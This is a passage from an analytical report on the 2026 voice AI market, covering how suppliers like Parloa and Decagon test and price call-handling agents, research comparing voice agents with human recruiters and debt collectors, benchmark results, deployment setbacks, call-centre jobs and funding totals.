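An airline's agent that takes a million calls a year could therefore pass 1,000 tests without a fault and still make 3,000 serious errors in that year. The rule also holds only if simulated callers behave like real ones, which is doubtful. Models from the same company may simulate the caller, run the agent and judge the result, and they could all miss the same ambiguity.

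Parloa tests the speech components separately. It measures how often recognisers get words wrong, especially in policy and account numbers, and uses blind listening tests to choose voices. Separate tests can miss errors that spread from one component to the next, but Parloa also tries new models in conditions close to live use, which should catch some of them.

Parloa puts new language models through a similar process. *We got early access to GPT-5.1 Thinking. Naturally, we tested it* describes the company's benchmarks for calling tools and following instructions, which matter more to a caller than elegant prose. When OpenAI first offered developers a direct speech model, Parloa tested it on a fictional airline, KronosJet, and concluded that a customer-ready version would need extensive testing and refinement. Parloa was still evaluating direct models in May 2026, two months before GPT-Live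 came out.

Matthäus Deutsch, a scientist at Parloa, told OpenAI that large customers keep a working system stable and switch models "only when the benefits are clear". They may therefore take a long time to start using a new model on calls, even if it tops a leaderboard.

Monitoring continues after release. After each call, other models summarise it, record why the customer rang and score the agent against the company's rules. Staff can follow the results on dashboards. Failed calls are also useful in the next round of simulations, because they contain situations the testers did not think of.

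### Paying by the seat, the minute or the result

Traditional business software often costs a fixed amount per seat, meaning per employee who uses it. Under this arrangement, a supplier loses income when its product replaces those employees. Sacra reports that one Decagon client cut its support team by 80 percent, which would have cut a per-seat supplier's income from that client by the same percentage.

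A price per minute, such as the 8 cents ElevenLabs charges for Eleven Realtime, follows the supplier's costs more closely. But the supplier also earns more when its agent is slow, for example 40 percent more if a five-minute job takes seven minutes.

Decagon charges by the conversation or by the resolution, according to Sacra. Clients who pay by the conversation are charged a fixed rate for every enquiry, with discounts for volume. A resolution costs more, but the client pays only when the agent solves the problem without human help. Parloa does not appear to publish a price list.

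A contract that charges for results, which sounds fairer to the client, has to define a result. Suppose an airline receives 100,000 calls a month and pays $1 for each one the agent resolves. Staff take over 20,000. Another 15,000 callers hang up before they get an answer, and 10,000 get an answer but call again about the same problem within a week. In 30,000 of the remaining 55,000 calls, the caller tells the agent that the problem is solved.

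| A call counts as resolved if | Calls billed | Monthly bill | Cost per lasting solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| no member of staff took over | 80,000 | $80,000 | $1.45 |
| the caller also stayed for an answer | 65,000 | $65,000 | $1.18 |
| the caller also did not ring again within a week | 55,000 | $55,000 | $1.00 |
| the caller also confirmed the solution | 30,000 | $30,000 | $0.55 |

The last column divides the bill by the 55,000 problems that stayed solved. The service is identical in every row, but the highest bill is more than two and a half times the lowest. Under the loosest definition, the airline pays for a failed call and then pays again for the repeat call if the agent doesn't hand that one off either. The strictest definition is unfair to the supplier, since many satisfied callers simply hang up.

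The definition of a resolution can also change which contract is cheaper. If the same supplier offers a flat rate of 70 cents per conversation, the airline would pay $70,000 however many calls are resolved. Paying $1 per resolution costs less only if fewer than 70 percent of calls count as resolved. Under the loosest definition 80 percent do, so the flat rate is cheaper. If the contract doesn't count callers who hang up early as resolved, the share falls to 65 percent and paying per resolution is cheaper.

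That loosest definition is containment, the measure Deepgram quotes for its drive-through software. Gozzo, of the rival agent company Ada, told OpenAI that many products could easily reach 80 to 100 percent containment while the conversations were "quite poor". Decagon advertises an average "deflection" rate above 80 percent, a term that usually means roughly the same thing. Decagon may define a resolution more strictly in its contracts, but those are not public. A client would also want to know who classifies the calls, because a supplier that classifies them itself in effect sets its own bill.

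### How different are the two companies?

Parloa began by automating phone calls. Ostwald had spent a day in an insurance call centre, where he heard staff handle the same password resets and policy questions repeatedly and realized that software could do much of the work. The company's first agents followed fixed rules, and it moved to language models after ChatGPT appeared. In SiliconANGLE's *Parloa raises $350M to make enterprise customer experience fully conversational* (2026), Kosub argues that the phone is still the most important channel, though many competitors began with chat.

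Decagon handled chat and email before it added voice. It does not publish what share of its revenue comes from phone calls. Investors in its Series D may have been paying largely for a text business, although Renbarger and others count the round among January's voice AI deals.

The products look similar. Both let staff who are not programmers write the agent's instructions, and both add stricter controls for steps that must not go wrong. Decagon's Agent Operating Procedures combine ordinary language with code. Parloa's stricter controls are fixed chains of steps.

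The companies disagree more openly about how to set up an agent. Decagon (2026) argues that clients have no time for long configuration or "armies of forward-deployed engineering", meaning engineers a supplier sends to work with a client. An investor in Parloa praises it for having such engineers. The practical difference may be small. According to a comparison published by ElevenLabs, Decagon also provides an implementation team, and deployment typically takes weeks. ElevenLabs competes with Decagon, but the claim is plausible, since somebody has to connect the agent to a client's old booking or billing system.

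ElevenLabs also describes Decagon as "primarily English-focused". Decagon's customers include Deutsche Telekom and Mercado Libre, a Latin American online retailer, so the description may be out of date. Parloa, which began in Europe, tests its agents in several languages and lets a company adapt one agent for different countries.

### Buying a voice from a competitor

Decagon does not make its own speech models. It announced a partnership with ElevenLabs when it introduced phone agents, and ElevenLabs remains one of its suppliers. ElevenLabs also sells complete agents to the same kind of client, and it cites its role as a supplier as a reason to choose it over Decagon. ElevenLabs' *Top 7 Decagon alternatives in 2026* says that Decagon cannot improve its voices on its own schedule and that sending audio to outside services adds delay.

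Both points are fair but limited, because Decagon uses more than one speech supplier and could switch to another. ElevenLabs also claims in its comparison that its combined system is faster and more natural than any set of separately chosen models could be. Artificial Analysis' live conversations, in which people preferred Google's agent, do not support this claim.

List prices show why ElevenLabs would want to sell the whole agent anyway. If an agent speaks for half of a five-minute call, the speech costs:

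2.5 minutes × $0.04 = 10 cents with v4 Turbo

ElevenLabs charges 40 cents for the same call on Eleven Realtime, excluding the language model. It therefore takes in about four times as much revenue when it replaces Decagon as when it supplies Decagon, though its costs are also higher and Decagon probably pays less than list price.

Decagon charges far more than either amount suggests. According to ElevenLabs, Decagon's contracts reportedly start at about $95,000 a year, which would buy nearly 1.2 million minutes of Eleven Realtime. Decagon helps clients set up the agent, which handles email and text messages as well as calls. Companies with capable engineers have the most to gain from buying directly from ElevenLabs.

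Parloa depends less on ElevenLabs. The Next Web reports that Parloa's platform uses Microsoft's cloud services for speech recognition, language models and text to speech. That makes Microsoft the more important supplier. The Next Web also asks whether Microsoft, SAP and Salesforce will eventually build the same functions into their own products.

For now, many of these companies would profit whichever seller wins. Andreessen Horowitz and Deutsche Telekom's investment unit, T.Capital, own shares in both ElevenLabs and Decagon, and Deutsche Telekom is a customer of both. In June, TELUS Digital, which runs customer service for other businesses, became a preferred partner for installing ElevenLabs' agents, according to TechIntelPro. TELUS Digital (2026) also announced a partnership with Parloa in October.

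### Partners and a much richer rival

Decagon let employees sell shares five weeks after its Series D, at the same $4.5 billion valuation. *Decagon closes employee tender at $4.5 billion valuation* (Zhang, 2026) announced the sale on 4 March. Because the sale came so soon after the round, the unchanged price is little evidence of how the business was doing.

Parloa has focused on finding other companies to sell or use its agents. The German software company SAP, already a customer, invested in Parloa and began connecting the agents to its own customer service software. The outsourcing companies TP, Concentrix and Foundever use Parloa's agents in the call centres they run for others. On 26 October Parloa (2026) announced that its platform was available as an SAP Solution Extension, an outside product that SAP sells alongside its own. This gives Parloa access to SAP's large customer base, but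 may make it harder for Parloa to leave SAP if the two companies later compete.

In January Kosub told TechCrunch that the number of competitors was "decreasing significantly" because few had raised as much money as Parloa. Since then, competition from large companies has increased. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, bought the agent company Forethought, and Google launched a platform for business agents.

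The largest challenge comes from Sierra, an American company that sells customer service agents. Sierra announced on 23 November, in *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), that it was raising $1.75 billion at a $30 billion valuation. The round is nearly three times what Parloa and Decagon raised together in January, and the valuation is four times their combined valuation. As far as public reports show, neither Parloa nor Decagon had announced a new funding round by early December.

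## Evidence on whether voice agents do the work

Sierra's $30 billion valuation, like ElevenLabs', makes sense only if companies keep paying for voice agents after the trials end. They probably will if the agents do the job about as well as people, or somewhat worse at a much lower price. Sellers publish plenty of success stories, but researchers have seldom compared voice agents with people doing the same work. In two large comparisons, one agent did slightly better than human recruiters at interviewing job applicants, and another did much worse than human callers at getting borrowers to repay.

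### Interviewing job applicants

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment conducted with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that is part of the outsourcing group TP. PSG hires call-centre staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. It received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI interviewer and 13,557 to a human one, and let the remaining 13,396 choose.

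The AI interviewer chained together speech recognition, a language model and text to speech. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI, then followed the same question guide as the recruiters. A human recruiter reviewed each interview and the applicant's scores on a standard test before deciding whether to make an offer, so the experiment tested how well the software gathered information, not how well it judged applicants.

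| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| were still employed a month later | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about ten more offers and eight more people still in the job after a month. These gains are small in absolute terms, but the sample was large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance. Only 15 percent of PSG's recruiters had predicted more offers.

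The software was more thorough, covering at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for the recruiters. Recruiters may also have been more generous to applicants they had not interviewed themselves. But if they had simply lowered their standards, more of the new hires would presumably have left within weeks. A later version of the paper by Jabarian and Henkel (2026) also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

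When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent picked the AI. Those who did had slightly lower test scores than those who picked a person. Of the interviews assigned to the AI, 5 percent ended because the applicant would not talk to it, and another 7 percent failed for technical reasons. In a survey that 14 percent of invited applicants completed, people found the AI less natural than a human interviewer but were about as likely to recommend the company. The share reporting gender discrimination was 3.3 percent with the AI and 6.0 percent with a person.

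The AI did not make hiring faster. Among successful remote applicants, the median time between interview and offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7, because recruiters took longer to finish their reviews. The whole process took 22 days instead of 19, although that difference was only marginally significant.

PSG's voice supplier is confidential, so Jabarian and Henkel based their cost estimate on ElevenLabs' list price of 8 cents a minute. The median AI interview lasted 9.6 minutes, which would cost 77 cents. They raised this to $1.30 to allow for other expenses, and put a human interview in a low-wage country at $2.48. With a set-up cost of $10,000, the number of interviews needed to break even is:

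$10,000 ÷ ($2.48 − $1.30) ≈ 8,475

On these figures, using the AI for 40,000 interviews would save about $37,000 after the set-up cost, and a supplier charging ElevenLabs' list price would receive about $31,000. In a high-wage country, where a human interview costs an estimated $6.37, the AI would pay for itself after fewer than 2,000 interviews. In the Philippines, it would never pay for itself if it cost $3.03 an interview. Low wages in the countries that do much of the world's call-centre work therefore limit what a voice company can charge.

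*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that the experiment covers one supplier, one labour market and one type of job. A month is also a short time to judge a hire. PSG had no say in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, he cautions that current voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

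### Asking people to pay

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses both AI and human debt collectors. Unlike job applicants, who want the interview to go well, borrowers who have missed a payment often do not want the call.

Each month the lender randomly selected a tenth of its larger newly overdue debts for a test. Software called half of the selected borrowers through the fifth day after the due date, and people took over on the sixth. People called the other half from the start. Choi and colleagues measured how much of the overdue sum each group repaid, giving slightly less weight to later payments.

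By the fifth day the software had collected 12 percentage points less than the human callers. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10, after people had taken over, and to 0.8 points by day 30, then barely changed for the rest of the year. Borrowers the software had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

A second comparison used the lender's rule that software alone handles debts of up to 300 yuan, about $42. People take over debts just above that limit by the sixth day, and borrowers on either side of the limit are otherwise very similar. The software's shortfall peaked at 9 points after about a month and was still 5 points after a year. The long-run gap was largest among borrowers with poor credit scores. Borrowers with good scores may have needed only a reminder, which software can provide.

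Human collectors called nearly one more time a day than the software did, so Choi and colleagues also compared only the first call each borrower answered in the randomised test. Conversations with the software were 31 seconds shorter on average, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the software.

The lender introduced its AI callers in 2018, and the data begin in 2021. The software sorted borrowers' answers into seven categories, replied from a script and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice. A modern agent would almost certainly hold a better conversation, but that might not close the whole gap, because people may feel less ashamed to disappoint a machine however well it talks.

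In a 2019 experiment by Luo and others, cited by Choi and colleagues, AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient human staff did. When the callers disclosed at the start that they were AI, their success rate fell by 80 percent. Companies in the European Union now have to make that disclosure. PSG's interviewer also disclosed that it was AI, with little apparent harm, so the effect of disclosure seems to depend on what the caller is asking for.

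At the Chinese lender, the software was less cost-effective than human callers even after subtracting the callers' pay, except on smaller debts, where it matched them. That comparison leaves out the cost of recruiting and training staff, which would favour the software, and the cost of developing the software, which would favour people.

### Calls to patients

Recent health care trials mostly test voice software as part of a larger service. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease*, a 2026 randomised trial, gave one group of heart patients a system that included automated calls. About 86 percent of them attended outpatient follow-up, compared with 73 percent of the control group. But the patients also filled in questionnaires and had other support, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the calls. Only 49.5 percent of the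 5,498 attempted calls connected.

A second trial tested an audio chatbot in an outpatient service, where nurses stepped in when the software detected an uncertain answer. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, reports that average satisfaction among 2,164 patients was 3.91 with the chatbot and nurses together and 3.39 with nurses alone. Patients had to repeat questions in 3.2 percent of cases with the chatbot and nurses, compared with 14.4 percent with nurses alone.

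The weak point was the alarm, which missed six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful, so no nurse was alerted to those six. The satisfaction result is also less certain than the number of patients suggests, because the same 20 nurses switched between the two arrangements every four hours and the analysis does not seem to have allowed for differences between nurses or shifts.

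### Simple bookings and difficult service cases

Changing a flight or a phone plan is harder for a voice agent than asking a set list of questions. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents on 278 such tasks from retail, airlines and telecoms. Most of the researchers work for Sierra, which sells customer service agents and so has an interest in showing that a voice model alone is not enough.

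A language model plays the customer, and speech software reads out its lines. The realistic version of the test adds accents, background noise, coughs, interruptions and gaps in the audio. At the end of the call, a program compares the company's database with what it should contain. An agent that mishears one letter of an email address and cannot recover may fail the identity check, and so the whole case.

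OpenAI's GPT-5, working in text, completed 85 percent of the cases. The voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent on a clean line and 26 to 38 percent under realistic conditions. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79 to 90 percent of them to the agent rather than the simulated customer.

Voice agents can score much higher on easier tasks. Artificial Analysis organised live conversations in which participants asked agents to do simple things, such as make a booking. Its *Ranking da Speech Agent Arena* gives the share of those tasks that each agent completed. Three of the models also appear in BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, which gives results on Sierra's test from spring 2026.

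| Model | Simple live tasks completed | Realistic service cases completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 (High) | 89.8% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 85.1% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (High) | 71.8% | 37.7% |

xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the best score on the realistic cases, at 52.1 percent. A seller could truthfully advertise that GPT-Realtime-2 completes nine tasks in ten, but a client with complicated calls could find that it completes four in ten.

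ElevenLabs' agent had a low popularity score, but in the live test it completed 90.5 percent of the tasks, the highest rate among the eight most popular agents. Its lead over two OpenAI models was too small to mean much. The Google agent that people liked best completed only 74.6 percent. *DuplexWorld* (2026) notes a similar split in EVA-Bench, where no system was good at both accuracy and conversation. A company that chooses an agent after a pleasant demonstration may therefore get one that completes fewer tasks.

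Simulated customers may also be easier to understand than real ones. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on recordings of people who hesitated, restarted sentences and changed their minds. The best system, GPT-Realtime, passed 60 percent of the tests. Self-corrections were among the most consistent causes of failure, as in the freight test. The chain in this test always replied, but took 10 seconds on average.

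These results predate GPT-Live's release in July. Artificial Analysis has since moved to a revised version of Sierra's test and added GPT-Live. GPT-Live uses a text model for reasoning, which could remove much of the gap, but mishearing a name on a bad line would still be a problem.

### What ElevenLabs and its customers report

In September 2026 ElevenLabs wrote that, in an analysis of its customers, voice agents resolved issues 31 percent faster than chat agents. Both are software, so the comparison does not show whether either is faster or better than a person. ElevenLabs did not explain how it chose the conversations or what counted as resolved.

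The choice of conversations alone could produce a difference of that size. Suppose simple problems take 4 minutes and hard ones 12, whether the customer speaks or types. If 80 percent of the voice cases are simple but only half of the chat cases are, the average times are:

voice: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 minutes

chat: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 minutes

Voice now looks 30 percent faster, even though it saves no time on any problem. An average of resolved issues also leaves out callers who gave up, and may include problems that came back. These distortions could also affect the faster resolutions that ElevenLabs reports at the financial companies Revolut and Klarna. ElevenLabs' 15 million weekly conversations indicate heavy use, but they don't measure how many callers got what they needed.

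In a before-and-after comparison with no control group, any change in staff, demand or season could look like an effect of the agent. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* has this weakness. It compares a medical practice's calls from December to February with those from March to May, after the practice adopted AI, and has no control group.

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, ran a fairer test on text chats in August 2024. According to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), the experiment covered 647 randomly selected workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba first separated the chats that AI could handle from those it could not. Some workers supervised the AI on the suitable chats, while a control group handled every chat themselves. A voice company could run the same experiment on phone calls, ideally also counting how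 many customers called again within a week.

Another unknown is how many callers will talk to a machine. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which simulates changes to a company's operations, had to assume a wide range for that share because no measurement had been published. The share of applicants who chose PSG's AI interviewer, 78 percent, is a poor substitute because they were mostly young job seekers, not customers with a complaint.

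Staniszewski of ElevenLabs also said in July that people who receive payment reminders from Revolut and Klarna are often more honest with an AI because they feel less shame, The Next Web reported. He gave no figures, but the claim is plausible, and PSG's AI interviewer also drew out more useful information.

In debt collection, however, shame may be one reason people pay. If a borrower calmly tells the software that they have no money, the lender can use that to offer a realistic repayment plan, but the borrower may also find it easier to refuse to pay. To show that this candour is worth paying for, ElevenLabs would need to report how much these borrowers eventually repaid compared with borrowers called by a person.

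### Two setbacks

By August 2025, the fast-food chain Taco Bell had installed voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs, and the software had handled two million orders. Customers shared videos of its mistakes, including one in which a man ordered 18,000 cups of water, but a few videos are weak evidence of its usual accuracy. Taco Bell's technology chief, Dane Mathews, told The Wall Street Journal that the results had been mixed and that the company was reconsidering where to use the software.

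Taco Bell kept the software and planned to advise restaurants on when to rely on it and when staff should listen in or take the orders themselves. Mathews thought people might do better at busy restaurants with long queues. This is reasonable, because one confused order delays every car behind it, but it means the software is least useful when staff are busiest.

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal.

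Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify the cuts. On a standard Australian week of 38 hours, 45 full-time employees work:

45 × 38 = 1,710 hours a week, or about 51 minutes for each call avoided

Few banking calls last that long, though the staff may have had other duties. In August the bank reversed the decision, said it had not properly considered all the relevant business needs, and apologised. It let the employees keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. The bot may have worked as intended on the calls it took, but the bank misjudged how much work that removed.

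### Where a person still checks the result

In the more encouraging trials, the conversations were simple and a person could catch many of the software's mistakes before they did harm. A recruiter reviewed every AI interview before making an offer, and a nurse could correct the audio chatbot's answers. When an agent changes a phone contract by itself, no one checks the change first, and in Sierra's test even the best voice model got that kind of work wrong about half the time.

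The evidence so far that voice agents work is strongest for calls that collect standard information, and fairly good for simple bookings. They also look promising for reminding people who already intend to pay. Calls that involve several rules and records are harder for them, although newer models may have improved on the spring results. The evidence against them is clearest for persuading people to do something unpleasant, but it is also the oldest.

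This matters for the price investors have paid. Short, predictable calls are the easiest to automate, but they bring in the least revenue each, and many suppliers can handle them. ElevenLabs and its rivals could charge more for difficult calls, which cost more to staff, but they have not published good evidence that their agents can complete them.

### Jobs in call centres

A voice agent can handle a large share of calls without replacing the same share of staff. Suppose a call centre receives 100 calls, half simple ones that take 4 minutes each and half hard ones that take 12, for a total of 800 minutes. If software finishes 40 of the simple calls, it handles 40 percent of the calls but saves only 160 minutes, or 20 percent of the total. The calls left to staff are longer on average, an effect that *RehearsalBench* also includes in its simulations.

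The work left to people can also become less rewarding. When the Chinese lender upgraded its software in 2021, the software collected about 3 percentage points more in the first five days. The people who took over on day six collected about 3 points less, because the easier borrowers had already paid. Part of their salary depended on how much they collected, so a company that keeps the same targets after such an upgrade may in effect cut its staff's pay.

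Companies may be able to shrink call centres without dismissing many people. Jabarian and Henkel cite estimates that up to 60 percent of American call-centre workers leave each year, and similar figures for the Philippines, where the industry employs more than 1.5 million people. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring could lose half its staff within a year without announcing any redundancies. The first sign of job losses may be fewer vacancies, including for the entry-level jobs that PSG's AI was interviewing for.

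## The size of the voice AI funding wave and how the rounds compare

Between 13 January and 4 February 2026, six companies announced funding rounds totaling $1.53 billion: ElevenLabs, Deepgram, LiveKit, Parloa, Decagon and Synthesia. Synthesia is a London company that makes videos with computer-generated presenters, mostly for staff training.

The table gives each company's ARR around the time of its round. The previous valuations come from funding rounds, so they exclude ElevenLabs' September 2025 tender offer. A dash marks a missing figure.

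| Company | Announced | Raised | Valuation | Previous valuation | Led by | ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram | 13 January | $130 million | $1.3 billion | – | AVP | $60 million (estimate) | 22 |
| Parloa | 15 January | $350 million | $3 billion | $1 billion, 8 months earlier | General Catalyst | over $50 million | under 60 |
| LiveKit | 22 January | $100 million | $1 billion | –, 9 months earlier | Index Ventures | – | – |
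| Synthesia | 26 January | $200 million | $4 billion | $2.1 billion, 12 months earlier | GV | $140 million or $150 million | 29 or 27 |
| Decagon | 28 January | $250 million | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion, 7 months earlier | Coatue, Index Ventures | – | – |
| ElevenLabs | 4 February | $500 million | $11 billion | $3.3 billion, 12 months earlier | Sequoia Capital | $330 million, later given as $350 million | 33 or 31 |

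The lower revenue figure for Synthesia comes from Stanciuc and the higher one from Seedcamp (2026), an early investor in the company.

Parloa's investors paid the most for each dollar of known revenue. PolyAI, a British competitor, raised $86 million in December 2025 at a $750 million valuation, according to Foster (2026), in *Voice AI in 2026*. PolyAI expected to end 2025 with $40 million of revenue, so its valuation was about 19 times revenue, a third of Parloa's multiple. Parloa's existing customers were increasing their spending by half each year, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the two companies had similar products and revenue and sold shares a month apart, so there was no standard multiple for voice AI revenue.

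Synthesia had nearly three times Parloa's revenue but a valuation only a third higher. Invezz's *Synthesia raises $200M at $4B valuation with Nvidia, Alphabet among backers* (2026) reports that Synthesia aimed for $200 million of ARR in 2026. If it met that target, its valuation multiple would fall to 20 times ARR.

### Why a video company counts as voice AI

Synthesia sells some of the same technology as ElevenLabs because its presenters need voices. A user can record a personal avatar with a webcam and pair it with a clone of their voice, according to SiliconANGLE's *Synthesia raises $200M at $4B valuation to build worker skills* (2026). The two companies also compete for some of the same work, such as adapting a training course for other countries. Synthesia planned to spend some of the new money on interactive agents for corporate training.

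But its customers pay for a finished video, and part of the $200 million will go toward making faces and gestures look right, so counting the whole sum as voice funding overstates the amount going into speech.

### From $559 million to more than $7 billion

Published totals for voice AI funding in the first quarter of 2026 differ more than twelvefold. The highest, more than $7 billion invested in voice AI start-ups, appears to come from *Voice AI Investment Surges as Enterprise Applications Gain Traction* (Renbarger, 30 April 2026). Renbarger names ElevenLabs, Synthesia and Runway as examples, including Runway, which is best known for video models, because it also generates a lot of speech. Neither this article nor Speech Technology's *Cash Flows in to Speech Company Coffers*, which repeats the total, attributes it to a data provider.

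The lowest total is $559 million across ten deals. CallSphere's *Voice AI Funding Rounds Q1 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells voice agents to small businesses, attributes it to Tracxn, which runs a database of start-ups. The figure does not fit the deals that CallSphere lists alongside it:

ElevenLabs + Deepgram = $500 million + $130 million = $630 million

If Tracxn counted ElevenLabs' round, its other nine deals totaled $59 million, too little to include any of the rounds raised by Deepgram, Parloa, Decagon or LiveKit. Tracxn may classify those companies under other headings, such as customer service software, or it may not have added their rounds yet. CallSphere also lists a $70 million round for Gradium, a Paris company that builds speech models, but Gradium raised that money in December 2025.

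A third count is easier to check because it defines its market and lists its deals. *All the funding deals in the conversational AI market*, from New Market Pitch, which sells market research, covers companies that do at least 70 to 80 percent of their business in assistants people talk or write to. Its 20 deals for the quarter total $1.63 billion. The definition includes companies that mainly handle text but excludes Synthesia and Runway. The list also omits LiveKit's January round, although it includes an earlier one.

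Adding the missing companies one step at a time shows how far the definition can move the total:

| Deals counted | Total for the first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tracxn's ten deals, as CallSphere reports them | $0.56 billion |
| New Market Pitch's 20 deals | $1.63 billion |
| Those 20 and LiveKit | $1.73 billion |
| Those 20, LiveKit, Synthesia and Runway | $2.24 billion |
| Renbarger's total | over $7 billion |

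The definition easily explains the gap between the first two totals. It may explain the last total too, but the funding for the companies Renbarger names falls about $4.8 billion short of $7 billion. The rest would have to come from many more deals, or from a few large companies for which speech is one feature among several. Without a list of deals, the $7 billion is poor evidence of how much money went into voice technology.

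Totals for earlier years have the same problem. Foster puts voice AI investment in 2024 at $2.1 billion, a figure that *AI Finds Its Voice* attributes to the research firm CB Insights. Activant Capital's *Voice Agents 2.0* (2025) gives $371 million for the same year and says that voice companies raised that amount again in the first seven months of 2025. Yet ElevenLabs, Parloa and Decagon alone raised $431 million in the first half of 2025, so Activant's 2025 figure must leave out at least one of them. The broad total for the first quarter of 2026 is 19 times Activant's narrow total for all of 2024, but much of that increase comes from the change of definition.

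Comparing quarters within one list avoids this. New Market Pitch lists 20 deals worth $1.07 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and 20 worth $1.63 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Funding rose by about half, and ElevenLabs' $500 million accounts for nearly all of the increase. The other 19 companies raised $1.13 billion, only 5 percent more than the previous quarter's total.

### A small part of a record quarter

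Investors put a record $330.9 billion into start-ups across 8,464 deals in the first quarter of 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). That was more than double the previous quarter's $128.6 billion. Voice and chat companies received about 0.5 percent of the money by New Market Pitch's count. Renbarger's higher total would be about 2 percent.

Voice AI's share of venture funding was down from 0.8 percent in the previous quarter, by New Market Pitch's count. The drop mostly reflects OpenAI's $122 billion raise, which was 75 times as much as all 20 companies on the list raised together. PitchBook (2026) calculated that five companies took $195.6 billion between them. The 20 companies received 1.2 percent of the roughly $135 billion that went to everyone else.

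CallSphere cites a total of $300 billion for all venture funding from the database company Crunchbase, which is within about 10% of KPMG's total. Data providers evidently agree much more on what counts as a venture deal than on what counts as voice AI.

### The same investors in several companies

Six high valuations in 23 days look like six votes of confidence in voice AI. But many investors voted more than once:

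| Investor | Voice companies it has backed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | ElevenLabs, Synthesia, Runway, PolyAI, Gradium |
| Index Ventures | LiveKit, Decagon, Netomi |
| Salesforce Ventures | ElevenLabs, LiveKit, Netomi |
| Andreessen Horowitz | ElevenLabs, Decagon |
| T.Capital (Deutsche Telekom) | ElevenLabs, Decagon |
| Evantic Capital | ElevenLabs, Synthesia |
| Hedosophia | Synthesia, PolyAI |
| SAP | Deepgram, Parloa |
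| Citi Ventures | Deepgram, PolyAI |

ElevenLabs' founders also invest in other voice AI companies. Staniszewski owns part of LiveKit, and Dąbkowski invested in a $50 million round for Bland, whose phone agents compete with ElevenAgents.

Netomi, a customer service company, competes directly with Decagon. Index has backed both, which shows that it expects the market to grow but is weaker evidence that Decagon in particular will win. Nvidia has a further reason to invest in many AI companies, since they are the main buyers of its chips.

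The overlap matters less for the prices, because the lead investors negotiated them and only Index led or co-led two of the six rounds. The bigger problem is that the lead investors were all reacting to the same news. Each could read about the others' deals, and general enthusiasm for AI would have pushed up every price at once.

Statisticians have a simple formula for how much several estimates are worth when their errors tend to go the same way:

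number of independent estimates they equal = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of estimates and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Nobody knows the correlation between venture investors' mistakes. If it were 0.2, the six valuations would carry as much information as three independent ones, and if it were 0.5, as much as 1.7 independent ones.

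An investor that has backed several voice companies has seen more customer contracts and running costs than one that has backed none. Its later investments may therefore be better informed than its first, though less independent.

### Will people mainly talk to AI?

Some investors expect speech to replace typing as the usual way to use AI, which would extend voice AI well beyond phone calls. Tom Hulme, a managing partner at GV, Google's venture capital arm, predicted in June 2025 that voice would be the next frontier for AI interfaces. In February 2026, Renbarger wrote that the recent rounds showed Hulme was likely right. The rounds are evidence that other investors agreed with him, but they are weak evidence of what users want. Hulme's firm also had a stake in the prediction, because GV led one of the rounds, Synthesia's Series E (Voica, 2026, *Synthesia raises $200 million Series E at $4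 billion valuation*).

Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, was more doubtful about voice in November 2025, pointing to the text box's usefulness and staying power. Anthropic had given its model Claude some voice functions, mainly for people whose hands were busy. Krieger also had a commercial interest in this view, because Anthropic earned its money from text and code.

Neither man appears to have returned to the question in public, but there is now newer evidence. When Krieger spoke, OpenAI's voice work had partly stalled, and its researchers were complaining internally that the voice models lagged behind the text ones. GPT-Live, released eight months later, narrowed that gap by passing hard questions to a text model. Investors have also become bolder. Scott Beechuk of the venture firm Norwest said that voice would be "the number one interface" between people and AI, though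 he was announcing an investment in Coval, a company that tests voice agents.

Two of the more successful voice products fit Krieger's view almost as well as Hulme's, because people talk and the software writes. Wispr Flow turns dictation into clean text, so its users speak into the text box instead of abandoning it. Abridge listens while a doctor sees a patient, then drafts the medical note. HonorHealth, a network of clinics and hospitals around Phoenix, bought 500 Abridge licences in February 2026 for a staff of about 3,000 physicians and physician assistants. Within two months more than 150 others were on a waiting list, Renbarger reports.

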